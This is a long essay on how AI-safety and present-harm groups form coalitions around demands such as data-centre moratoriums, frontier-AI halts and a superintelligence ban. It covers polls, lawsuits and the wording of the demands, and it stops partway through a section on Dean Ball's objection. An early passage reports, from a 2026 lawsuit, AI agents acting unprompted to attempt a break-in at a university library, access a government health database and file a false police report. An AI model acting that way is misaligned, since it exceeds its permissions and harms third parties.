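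Public Citizen, founded by Ralph Nader, usually fights over drug prices, unsafe products and corporate money in politics. It fits the description of a present-harm group, but its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) has a headline about bioweapons and cyberattacks. A consumer group can argue that a company shouldn't sell a product it can't control without having a theory of superintelligence.

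Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples of AI agents breaking rules without being told to, including attempts to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the defendants. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and in November Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

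Critics could dismiss such statements as marketing in 2023, but in a lawsuit the plaintiffs can use them as admissions, and the companies can't easily tell a judge that they were exaggerating. The plaintiffs can also address both present and future harm, because they describe the break-ins as early examples of the same loss of control that could later kill people.

The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. The law requires plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property themselves, and these four say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

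The legal form also determined which harms the case includes. Hacking fits the claim well, but stolen artwork, biased hiring software and lost jobs would each need different plaintiffs and different law. The reasons for the freeze therefore suit existential-risk groups better than artists or unions. An injunction would also bind only five companies, not their competitors in China. The case is only a few weeks old, so it provides little evidence yet of whether a court would grant such a demand, but the coalition now has a specific judge who could grant it.

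Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyer is among the plaintiffs' counsel, had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March alongside the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and several unions. Some of the people who worked together on that platform later joined in a much narrower request.

### Groups that still refuse

Three days after the call for a moratorium, 80 organisations and experts endorsed nearly the opposite approach in *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter from MAP-AI, a project run by a law university in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative. They wanted governments to base AI rules on international human rights law, and they recommended several overlapping initiatives over a single treaty with a single regulator. They also asked that urgency not stop the public from taking part.

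The signatories welcomed the warnings from AI company leaders and employees, but wrote that these should reinforce, not displace, concern about harms that researchers had documented for years, such as discrimination and the exploitation of data workers. This is a much milder form of the distraction claim, because the signatories no longer say that the danger is imaginary.

They also want laws to be narrowly tailored, with safeguards against "inappropriate government action" and against companies capturing the regulators. A worldwide halt would probably require governments to monitor who owns large amounts of computing power, and organisations that oppose state surveillance have reason to be wary of that. Google, Meta and Microsoft are members of the Global Network Initiative, so it would be unlikely to sponsor a moratorium on their products.

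In Britain, ten organisations and experts, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the children's charity 5Rights, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 17 November, just after the government missed a deadline to respond to a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights. They asked for a bill that would put duties on everyone who builds or uses AI, ban systems that are incompatible with human rights, create an independent regulator and allow no exemptions. They also wanted Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Their examples included Black people losing access to housing and welfare because of AI systems, and they didn't mention extinction or a halt.

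Their choice makes sense because a British prime minister could introduce that bill but could do little to stop an American company from training a model. A halt on frontier AI would also do nothing about the welfare system, since the software involved is often fairly simple. If the two camps had to agree on a single request to Burnham, it would barely address the problem at least one of them cares about.

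Some people from both camps have signed a joint text that asks for little. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who fear losing control of AI, signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* with Kate Crawford, Alondra Nelson and Lucy Suchman, who are known for work on AI's social effects. They warn about weapons, discrimination and data centres' use of water and electricity, and call for AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. They ask governments for urgency and a more inclusive global dialogue, which is a statement of principle. It shows that these people can sign the same text, which wasn't obvious in 2023.

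AI safety groups have moved in a similar direction. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three governance groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems. They listed human rights violations and the manipulation of children among the crises that governments should prevent, but their demand was still for a limit on self-improvement. Citing a harm as a reason is easier than including it in the demand, and the people who suffer that harm can tell which of these a group has done.

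#### Keeping other issues out

Existential-risk writers have their own reasons to refuse a joint list of demands. *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to people who wanted the book's campaign to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, and who thought "anti-AI" would be a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". It calls for the largest possible coalition for a ban on superintelligence, including people who like AI art, self-driving cars or AI in schools.

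They encourage people to keep working on those causes separately, and they promise to work with anyone who wants to stop the race to superintelligence. They object to making people agree on a long list of loosely related questions before they can cooperate on survival. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a separate danger and set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

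There is a strong argument against adding issues, since every extra demand gives some possible supporters a reason not to join. California's nuclear freeze campaigners cut a passage on social spending for that reason, and they may have needed the votes this saved.

The comparison with the Cold War is weaker. Both superpowers already believed nuclear war was a real danger, and each could destroy the other, so neither had to persuade the other to care. A union that doubts superintelligence is coming would need persuading. The hotline between the superpowers also took nothing away from either side's other goals, whereas a union would contribute money and its members' time, and might reasonably ask what it gets if the coalition wins. Washington State's carbon tax proposal lost support from groups that wanted a carbon price but had no part in writing the proposal. *Keep the Coalition Large* gives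 present-harm groups a similar role by welcoming them into a campaign whose demand other people have already chosen.

The shared danger may be enough to unite a coalition of worried individuals, but a coalition of organisations also has to persuade boards and members who joined for other reasons. Steedly and Foley found that having allies was more closely linked to success than having limited goals. This is some reason to make concessions to win allies, but none of the 53 groups they studied thought that losing meant extinction.

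### Where cooperation held

In the state-law fight and the lawsuit, where the two camps cooperated, a particular body had to make a decision that both expected to affect them. Senators had to vote on one provision, and the judge will have to grant or refuse one injunction. A pending decision isn't enough if it matters to only one camp. The British groups were waiting for an overdue reply from the prime minister, but only the human-rights side had a stake in what he would write.

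Each partner also saw its own concern in the demand. The ban on state laws threatened the law that nearly every partner cared about most. The September signatories wrote their own issues into the exit conditions, and Public Citizen could treat frontier AI as an unsafe product. In 2023, by contrast, Gebru and colleagues had found only a few of their issues in the pause letter, which listed them after the call for a pause and was written by people they distrusted.

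Who wrote a statement may have mattered as much as its content. By 2026, present-harm groups were including the claim that AI could threaten humanity in documents they had drafted, alongside harsh criticism of the companies. This let them make the claim without appearing to join another movement. An existential-risk group that wants their support might do better to sign their text than to ask them to sign its own.

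Partners stopped cooperating when a demand would have taken something away from one of them. Greer would not support rules that damage open-source models, and the MAP-AI signatories would not give up open procedures to move faster. Building-trades unions would lose work under a data-centre moratorium. Rewording the demand would not resolve these conflicts, because the partners disagree about the policy itself.

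Another possible explanation for the whole pattern is that events changed people's minds. Between the quarrel of 2023 and the moratorium call of 2026, AI agents began to break into real organisations and the heads of the largest companies asked to slow down. Perhaps any reasonable demand would have gained allies after that. The state-law fight is the best evidence against this, since its alliance formed a year before the July 2026 incident. But its demand was also the easiest to agree on, because nobody had to say what should happen next.

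These alliances are few and mostly young, and only the state-law alliance has faced a serious attempt to split it by offering some members a deal. It may soon face another. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and stress the need for regulation, as Swenson reported. Existential-risk groups would gain a lot from a federal law on frontier AI, but companies would probably want it to override state laws in return. An existential-risk group might accept that trade to get binding limits on the most dangerous models. A child-safety group or a union with a good state law would have much less reason to accept it, so after Cruz's failed offer, companies would probably approach existential-risk groups first.

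## Comparing the candidates and settling on one, several or none

Coalition partners who would respond differently to the same offer from Congress will also rank demands differently. A simple procedure can show whether they disagree about their chances of winning or about how much a win would be worth, though no procedure can remove the disagreement.

### A procedure

1. Each partner lists the demands it could sign in public, including any it would merely tolerate, and separately lists those it would campaign against.
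2. The partners strike out every demand that a needed partner would campaign against. A partner is needed if the official who could grant the demand probably wouldn't do so without that partner's support.
3. For each remaining demand, they name who could grant it and estimate the chance of that happening by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028.
4. Each side rates from 0 to 10 what a win would be worth to it, before seeing the other side's ratings.
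5. They combine the numbers into a score, then change the shakiest ones and check whether the same demand still comes first.

Step 2 depends on distinguishing groups that oppose a demand from groups that don't care about it. Fight for the Future would oppose a halt that restricted open-source models, so a coalition that needed digital-rights groups would have to exempt those models or drop the halt. A parents' group that isn't interested in data centres wouldn't be an obstacle to a moratorium on them.

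### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a coalition of existential-risk groups and present-harm groups has three demands left on its list: a moratorium on new data centres, a ban on superintelligence, and a halt to frontier AI that ends when companies meet safety and rights conditions. All the chances and ratings below are invented.

| Demand | Chance | Worth to existential-risk groups | Worth to present-harm groups | Chance times worth, for each side | Product | Sum |
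| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre moratorium | 0.30 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 and 1.80 | 1.08 | 2.40 |
| Superintelligence ban | 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.50 |
| Frontier halt with conditions | 0.06 | 8 | 5 | 0.48 and 0.30 | 0.144 | 0.78 |
| Data-centre moratorium, if building moves elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.06 and 1.80 | 0.108 | 1.86 |

Multiplying the chance by the worth gives each side's expected gain. Multiplying the two gains gives the score, which is high only if both sides gain. The economist John Nash proposed this way of choosing between bargains in 1950. It suits a coalition because nobody can say whether a nurses' union and an existential-risk group mean the same thing by a 6. If one side doubled all its ratings, every product would double and the ranking would stay the same. Adding the gains instead would give more influence to the side that used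 bigger numbers.

On the original numbers, the moratorium scores highest by a wide margin. Existential-risk groups rate the superintelligence ban highest, but it comes last overall because present-harm groups get almost nothing from it.

Companies might respond to the moratorium by building elsewhere, so that it barely slows frontier AI. Existential-risk groups' rating of it would then fall from 2 to 0.2, its score would drop to 0.108, and the frontier halt would score higher. The two demands tie when that rating is about 0.27. The moratorium would still have the higher plain sum, because the present-harm groups' gain of 1.80 is larger than both sides' combined gains from the halt. A coalition that chose by the sum would ask existential-risk groups to campaign for something that did almost nothing for them, and they would probably leave.

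The halt could also overtake the original moratorium if its chance of success were about 16 per cent instead of 6. Partners who disagree about which demand to choose can therefore ask each other whether building would move elsewhere, and what would have to happen for a halt to have a 16 per cent chance.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The most serious omission is probably strength of preference, which the 0-to-10 scale caps. A person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might think a ban is worth hundreds of times as much as a data-centre moratorium, rather than four and a half times as much. If existential-risk groups rated both the ban and the halt a hundred times higher, the moratorium would stay at 1.08 and the halt would rise to 14.4. The scale forces these groups to understate how much they care, and they may reasonably refuse to use it.

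The choice also depends heavily on which candidates are listed. Suppose somebody adds mandatory safety standards for the most powerful models, with an invented chance of 0.25 and ratings of 4 and 3. The standards score 0.75, which is below the original moratorium but far above the halt. They are neither side's favourite, so a coalition that listed only its members' favourites would never consider them.

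The model assumes that the members of each side agree with one another, but present-harm groups include nurses who want a moratorium and civil-liberties lawyers who have no view on data centres. It leaves out what a campaign costs and what happens to the partners if they lose. It also assumes that a demand is either won or lost, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign got a resolution that its supporters and opponents both claimed as a victory.

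Finally, the score compares each demand with getting nothing, whereas Nash's own rule measures each side's gain over what it would get without a deal. Both sides could campaign separately, so the two methods can give different answers.

### What polls can say about the odds

Polls are the easiest evidence to find for step 3, but small changes in a question can move the answer by tens of points.

Both camps' main concerns are popular. In an October 2026 poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, so neither existential-risk groups nor unions can use this poll to argue that their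 issue should come first.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a larger gap. Although 73 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. A demand that covered both dangers would probably appeal to more people than one that covered only AI acting on its own.

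**Halts on frontier AI** poll well when respondents aren't offered an alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Common Dreams reported a survey by the progressive firm Data for Progress in which 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

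When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47 per cent chose to slow down and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from a September 2026 poll, gives the same preference for slowing over stopping. These results are consistent with many people accepting a pause but preferring a slowdown. Slowing and stopping together drew 77 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll, which is a good argument for Team Human's "slow down AI".

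**Data-centre moratoriums** show the same pattern more sharply. In a May 2026 poll of 4,118 registered voters, 66 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans supported a national halt (Heatmap, *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*). When another pollster asked 2,202 voters in July to choose between a halt to all new data centres and "clear rules" on transparency, community input and electricity bills, 57 per cent chose the rules and 23 per cent the moratorium (ARI, *Data Center National Polling*, 2026).

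The stated purpose of a moratorium matters too. Becker and Sagatelova found in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* that voters were worried about their energy bills but did not think a ban was the best way to lower them. They work for Third Way, a centrist think tank that doubts there is much public demand for a moratorium.

Polls give different results even on whether people want a data centre near them. In March 2026, Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), while the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49 per cent. The gap is probably due largely to undecided respondents, since Gallup had almost none and a quarter of people in Annenberg's later poll took neither side. The trend within each series is more useful than the level.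 Annenberg's figure rose by 12 points in four months, and opposition reached 75 per cent in an August Heatmap poll, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

**Safety standards** are the only demand here that seems to win however pollsters ask. In June 2026, voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of independent standards even if they slowed development. In an Oregon poll that OPB (2026) covered, 89 per cent wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models, while 66 per cent supported temporarily blocking data centres. But "standards" can mean almost anything, and many respondents probably imagined stricter ones than a legislature would pass.

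Campaigners preparing for a referendum should look at the yes-or-no polls, because voters will face that choice, but those preparing for a legislature should look at the polls with alternatives, because opponents will supply one. Senators offered the build-down as an alternative to colleagues who didn't want to vote for a nuclear freeze. Data-centre companies can likewise offer "clear rules", and AI companies voluntary pacing.

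Even the right poll shows only the support a demand starts with. Support for Washington State's carbon measures fell by about 20 points once the campaigns began, and AI demands haven't yet faced comparable advertising. Gage reports that AI political groups had raised more than $185 million for the 2026 elections and spent only $55.3 million on candidates by September. Popularity and money don't reliably produce a win either. In a New York congressional primary, groups that favour AI safety spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's frontier-AI law, and he lost 39 per cent to 35.

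A demand's odds also depend on who has to approve it. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Democrats have since won back Congress, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The bill's chance of becoming law before the next president takes office has probably gone up, but it is probably still not much above a few per cent.

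### Where data-centre moratoriums have won

Halts on data centres have won far more often than any other halt related to AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and only one town voted in favour of the data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that worries about electricity costs and local control drove the vote.

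New York's statewide moratorium shows how quickly an official can change position. In the spring, Governor Kathy Hochul called data centres a local decision and signalled opposition to a broad moratorium. The legislature passed a one-year pause in June. In July Hochul set that bill aside as too complex and imposed a pause of up to a year by executive order, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The order stops state permits for the largest data centres while regulators write rules on energy, water and the environment. Hochul was running for re-election, and high utility bills were a campaign issue.

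New York was also an easy place to win, because the biggest data centres weren't going there. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a similar bill because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Lawmakers have proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen states, and by July most had made little progress.

Texas is a harder test because companies do want to build there. Greg Abbott, a Republican governor who had spent years recruiting data centres, paused new grid connections over the summer pending a state audit. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa then won the governorship after calling on Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. The legislature will be in session by the time Hinojosa takes office in January, so she will have to say which restrictions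 she wants.

Local governments sometimes lack the power to grant what campaigners ask for. In Ypsilanti, Michigan, the township board voted for a six-month moratorium on large expansions of the electricity supply, and the local water board refused to serve data centres for up to a year. The University of Michigan still says it will build its data centre there, according to In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*.

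### Whether they slow frontier training

Community opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion worth of data centre projects in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures reported in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026). Gage cites the same tracker for 75 projects worth $130 billion that communities blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. But these figures combine cancelled projects with late ones, and they don't show how many companies then built somewhere else.

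Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a shortage of data centres could slow it, but companies could also build overseas. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes limits on American capacity as a reason to study frontier data centres abroad. *Resolved*, an essay for student debaters, argues that if the United States paused construction, computing power would move to the Gulf, Europe and Southeast Asia, raising costs and creating new security risks. If that happened, existential-risk groups would have gained a modest delay, and the chips might end up in countries where those groups had less influence.

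Some people who fear advanced AI add that existing data centres would keep running. Companies could spend their construction money on research or on power plants for when construction resumed, and could keep improving the software that turns a trained model into a useful agent. On this view, even a year without construction might delay frontier AI by only a few months. Others answer that researchers need large amounts of computing to discover better methods, so scarce computing would slow research as well as training runs. The two groups disagree about how much recent progress came from larger experiments, and the question is unresolved.

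A moratorium's effect depends heavily on its design. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing both the construction and the upgrading of AI data centres, according to Mollenkamp's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*. Including upgrades would stop companies getting round the ban by putting newer chips into old buildings. Their bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, making it harder for companies to move abroad. The bill was unlikely to advance.

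Estimates for the worked example can easily go wrong. A 30 per cent chance might be about right for a moratorium in another state like New York, which would do almost nothing to slow frontier training. A rating of 2 or more from existential-risk groups might be about right for the national bill, which has a far smaller chance. If organisers combine the state version's chance with the national version's rating, the moratorium will look much better than either version is. They should put the two versions on separate lines.

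Present-harm groups have a similar but smaller problem. A local ban protects one town's water and electricity bills, but the company may take the same data centre to a poorer town with less organised opposition. Protesters in Ypsilanti chanted that they didn't want the data centre there or anywhere else, but their township could act only within its own borders.

### Unions on both sides

Opposition from construction unions may rule out the data-centre moratorium at step 2. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to urge their elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres, according to an NPR interview carried by WLRN (2026). The union argues that bans "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs" and cost communities tax revenue (E&E News, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*).

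Other construction unions have gone further and joined tech companies in pushing back against local opponents of data centers (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). In August, Meta announced a national partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents 3 million construction workers (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*). Some construction unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose projects (Business Report, *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*).

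Unions whose members expect AI to change or replace their work are on the other side. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) supports the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium and is working with National Nurses United. AAUP argues that nurses and educators are seeing the disruption early and that working people should have a democratic say in how the technology develops. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes the AFL-CIO, which has unions on both sides, as nearing a possible turning point.

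Whether the coalition needs the construction unions depends on who can grant its demand. Despite the unions' opposition, local campaigners won nearly every ballot measure in November and Hochul imposed New York's pause. A Democratic Congress would be harder to win over without them, because many of its members rely on construction unions for money and volunteers. When Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania proposed standards for data centres, union leaders helped write them. The standards would require developers to pay prevailing wages, submit plans for training workers and create at least 200 construction jobs.

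Jacobin argues that public hostility to data centres lets construction unions demand more from AI companies on safety, job protection and a share of the profits. Such a demand could unite labour, but it depends on the data centres being built. An existential-risk group would have little reason to campaign for it and might worry that it would weaken opposition to new sites.

A frontier halt might do better with these unions. They are campaigning against moratoriums on construction, and a halt on training wouldn't stop electricians from finishing a building. They could still object, because a company that can't train larger models may not need as many data centres. The AFL-CIO's technology institute backed the spirit of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes a conditional ban on superintelligence, so at least the federation isn't opposed in principle to restricting what companies may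 train. Organisers should ask the electricians whether they object to the specific text, since an official objection would do less damage now than in the middle of a campaign.

### Why organisers choose one demand

PauseAI makes a fairly clear case for campaigning on a single demand. The group treats a pause, eventually secured by a binding treaty, as a means of preventing catastrophe, and its leaders say they would support something better. They chose the pause because it would buy time, and because they think a movement can't organise around a carefully balanced list of policies. Their experience with politicians supports this. At a PauseAI conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, a member told them that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. Hundreds of voters making the same request would help such a politician more than another good briefing.

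People can make the same demand for different reasons. An organiser of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, so volunteers steer meetings with politicians back to extinction when somebody raises data centres. At a London march that month, which drew about 300 people, several organisations had agreed in advance to ask for a pause, and their speakers gave many different reasons for it. One participant who feared extinction complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned it. The shared demand let people with different concerns march together, but the fear of extinction that had led PauseAI to make it was easy to leave out.

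Other campaigners prefer an ambitious demand because they doubt that modest ones are much easier to win. They cite the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which covered only very large models and would have required developers to write safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. AI companies fought it hard anyway. These campaigners argue that if opponents will fight any rule that matters, a coalition loses little by asking for a pause, and doing so makes milder rules look more reasonable. But in 2025 Newsom signed a lighter frontier-AI law, so asking for less did eventually win something, although the law may not be strong enough to satisfy these campaigners.

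### A platform, a sequence or separate campaigns

A platform of several demands suits partners who want to act together but can't agree on a priority. Organisers of the "dump Big Tech" protests in August 2026 combined data centres, schools, jobs, surveillance and corporate money in elections. More than a thousand people took part in over 40 actions, and each local group chose its own target. Protesters in New Jersey criticised a congressman for taking money from AI firms, and more than 300 people in New York rallied outside Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use in deportations. The clearest concessions came in Ypsilanti, where protesters' demands to local officials concerned a single building. Whoever receives a platform can also choose which demand to grant, and will usually choose the easiest.

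A coalition can take up each side's demand in turn, starting with one it can win. Gage describes progressive populists who see the data-centre moratorium as a way to make room for wider AI policy, and others who hope a tax on AI use (a "token tax") would bring companies to the negotiating table. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would write a sequence into law by letting construction resume only after Congress had regulated AI and its effects on energy costs and the environment. Six months later Sanders was asking for a ban on superintelligence, though he hadn't won the moratorium.

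With the invented numbers, whether a sequence makes sense depends on how winning the moratorium affects the chance of a later frontier halt. Suppose building would move elsewhere, making the moratorium itself worth only 0.2 to existential-risk groups. If winning it would raise the chance of a halt from 6 to 12 per cent, those 6 extra percentage points are worth 0.48 to them, because they rate the halt at 8. The moratorium's total worth rises to 0.68, well above the 0.27 it needs to come first. But if politicians felt they had dealt with AI and the chance of a halt fell to 3 per cent, the moratorium would be worth slightly less than nothing to these groups, and they should refuse to work for it.

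There isn't much evidence on which of these would happen. Leuschner and Hellmeier found that protests became more common in the week after governments made concessions, but their study covered autocracies and short periods. Engelfried quotes Seth Gladstone of the environmental group Food & Water Watch as saying that data centres have spread so fast that "the only adequate response is to press the pause button". People who join for that reason may be satisfied with rules on water and electricity. Organisers could find out at little expense by asking supporters of successful local bans whether they would sign a demand about frontier AI, before building a strategy that assumes they would.

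A sequence that starts with county moratoriums and reaches a treaty after ten years would be too late for someone who expects superintelligence in three, though reasonable for someone worried about electricity bills. Existential-risk groups that agree to have their demand come second should ask for a date when the coalition will take it up.

Separate campaigns avoid these arguments because each group keeps the demand it cares about. Suppose that, campaigning alone, present-harm groups have a 25 per cent chance of winning the original moratorium and existential-risk groups have a 4 per cent chance of winning the superintelligence ban. Existential-risk groups expect 0.86 from separate campaigns, including what they gain if the others win the moratorium. They would expect only 0.60 from a joint campaign for the moratorium, so on these numbers they should stay out, although present-harm groups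 would do better with their help. If the separate campaigns had only 15 and 2 per cent chances, existential-risk groups would expect 0.48 from them, and both sides would gain by joining.

The choice between one demand and several depends heavily on how much a coalition improves the odds of winning. Steedly and Foley found that allies help, so there is reason to expect a real improvement. But the data-centre movement gives reason to doubt it, since local groups won dozens of votes without waiting for a national coalition to agree on anything.

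Groups can also share one demand and divide the work. PauseAI uses the activist Bill Moyer's four movement roles: citizens who spread understanding, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force an issue into public view, and change agents who organise everyone else. PauseAI organises voters and leaves most of the detailed lobbying to policy groups such as ControlAI. It protests to show politicians how many voters care, and it won't work with people it expects to use violence. Dividing the work this way, like a positive radical flank effect, depends on outsiders telling the groups apart. PauseAI already has to explain that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leaders.

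A coalition that chooses no common demand can still agree on what its members will refuse. Existential-risk groups, parents and unions could keep their own campaigns and promise not to support any federal deal that overrode the state laws the others depend on. The AI Policy Institute found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested, so the promise would lose members little public support. Before making the promise, existential-risk groups should decide whether they would keep it if companies offered them concessions to break it.

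## Writing the demand so that it can be checked and not emptied

A coalition that demands a halt has to word the demand carefully, because loose wording has badly hurt earlier campaigns. Nobody could measure the threshold in the 2023 pause letter, and the House of Representatives amended the nuclear freeze resolution until both sides could claim to have won. An official needs answers to six questions to grant a halt, and one who only wants to look helpful will exploit any that the campaigners leave open.

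### Six questions and three texts

| Question | Wording that leaves it open | Wording an outsider could check | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stops? | "AI" | Training new general-purpose models | Slogan |
| Above which threshold? | "Powerful systems" | A stated amount of computing, which experts review every year | Supporting document |
| Who is bound? | "The industry" | Every company that trains or sells such models in the country | Signed sentence |
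| Who checks? | "Independent experts" | A named agency that may enter data centres and read training records | Supporting document |
| When does it end? | "When it's safe" | When that agency certifies that models have passed published tests | Signed sentence |
| What happens to systems already in use? | No mention | They stay on sale, but companies may not make them more capable | Supporting document, unless people would lose something |

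A campaign usually has a slogan, a sentence or two that people sign, and a document that lobbyists take to meetings. The slogan only needs a verb and the thing to be stopped. The signed sentence should add who must act and when the halt ends, because who joins depends on those details. Someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants a temporary pause can both chant "Freeze AI", but they will react very differently to "until inspectors certify it".

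The first two texts should not include numbers, because numbers go out of date. If the 2023 letter had put its threshold in an annex, campaigners could have replaced GPT-4 with a newer model without changing what people had signed.

Existing systems are the exception in the last row. If a halt would take away a tool that signatories use at work, they should learn this before they sign rather than later from an opponent's advertisement.

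### The Statement on Superintelligence, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is one sentence long. Its first signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

| Clause | What it settles | What it leaves open |
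| --- | --- | --- |
| "We call for" | Nothing yet | Which government or company should answer |
| "a prohibition" | The signatories want more than a slower pace | Whether they want a law, a treaty or both, and with what penalties |
| "on the development" | Companies couldn't build the system in secret and just not sell it | Whether research that leads towards it counts |
| "of superintelligence" | Today's products can stay | How anyone would recognise the thing |
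| "not lifted before there is" | Both conditions are necessary | Whether they are enough |
| "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | Companies can't judge their own systems | Which scientists decide, and how many must agree |
| "strong public buy-in" | Experts can't decide alone | Which public, and how anyone would measure it |

The sentence itself doesn't define superintelligence. The introduction printed above it describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, as reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement. Hardin's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at 60 per cent of these tasks and did very badly at the rest would be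 superintelligence under the press release but not under the introduction.

Stuart Russell, who signed, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. He has a point, since people don't call the approval process for medicines a ban on medicines. But his description covers only one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition. If scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would stay for a reason other than safety.

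Russell's reading probably helped to recruit people who dislike bans. It would also let a legislator claim to have met the statement's demand by passing a law that set safety standards for the largest models. That would satisfy some signatories and leave others feeling cheated. Opponents ignored the distinction anyway. Thezvi reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the view that this was a "Stop AI" letter. Krishnan had also said superintelligence wasn't coming soon, in which case the prohibition would stop very little for years.

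#### Consensus and buy-in

The consensus condition would be easier to check if the statement named a body to judge it. Otherwise, each side will count the scientists who agree with it. One candidate is the new UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which, according to Aguirre, warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". A supporting document could require, for example, that four-fifths of that panel agree. Campaigners would then have to defend their choice of panel, and a government that disliked the panel's findings might try to change its membership.

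"Buy-in" is harder to define, and the institute's own publicity shows how loosely public opinion can be counted. In its poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported the current unregulated development. A company could do the reverse and count everyone who doesn't object as a supporter.

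Companies can also try to create buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI so that people would not stop it. A reader of thezvi's blog had the opposite complaint, arguing that no technology from fire to the mobile phone had public approval in advance, so the condition was an excuse to hold AI back forever. Requiring a vote in a legislature or a referendum would answer both concerns fairly well, but it would tie the condition to one country.

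### Dean Ball's objection

The most serious criticism of the exit conditions came from Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He debated Tegmark in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast hosted by Shapira.

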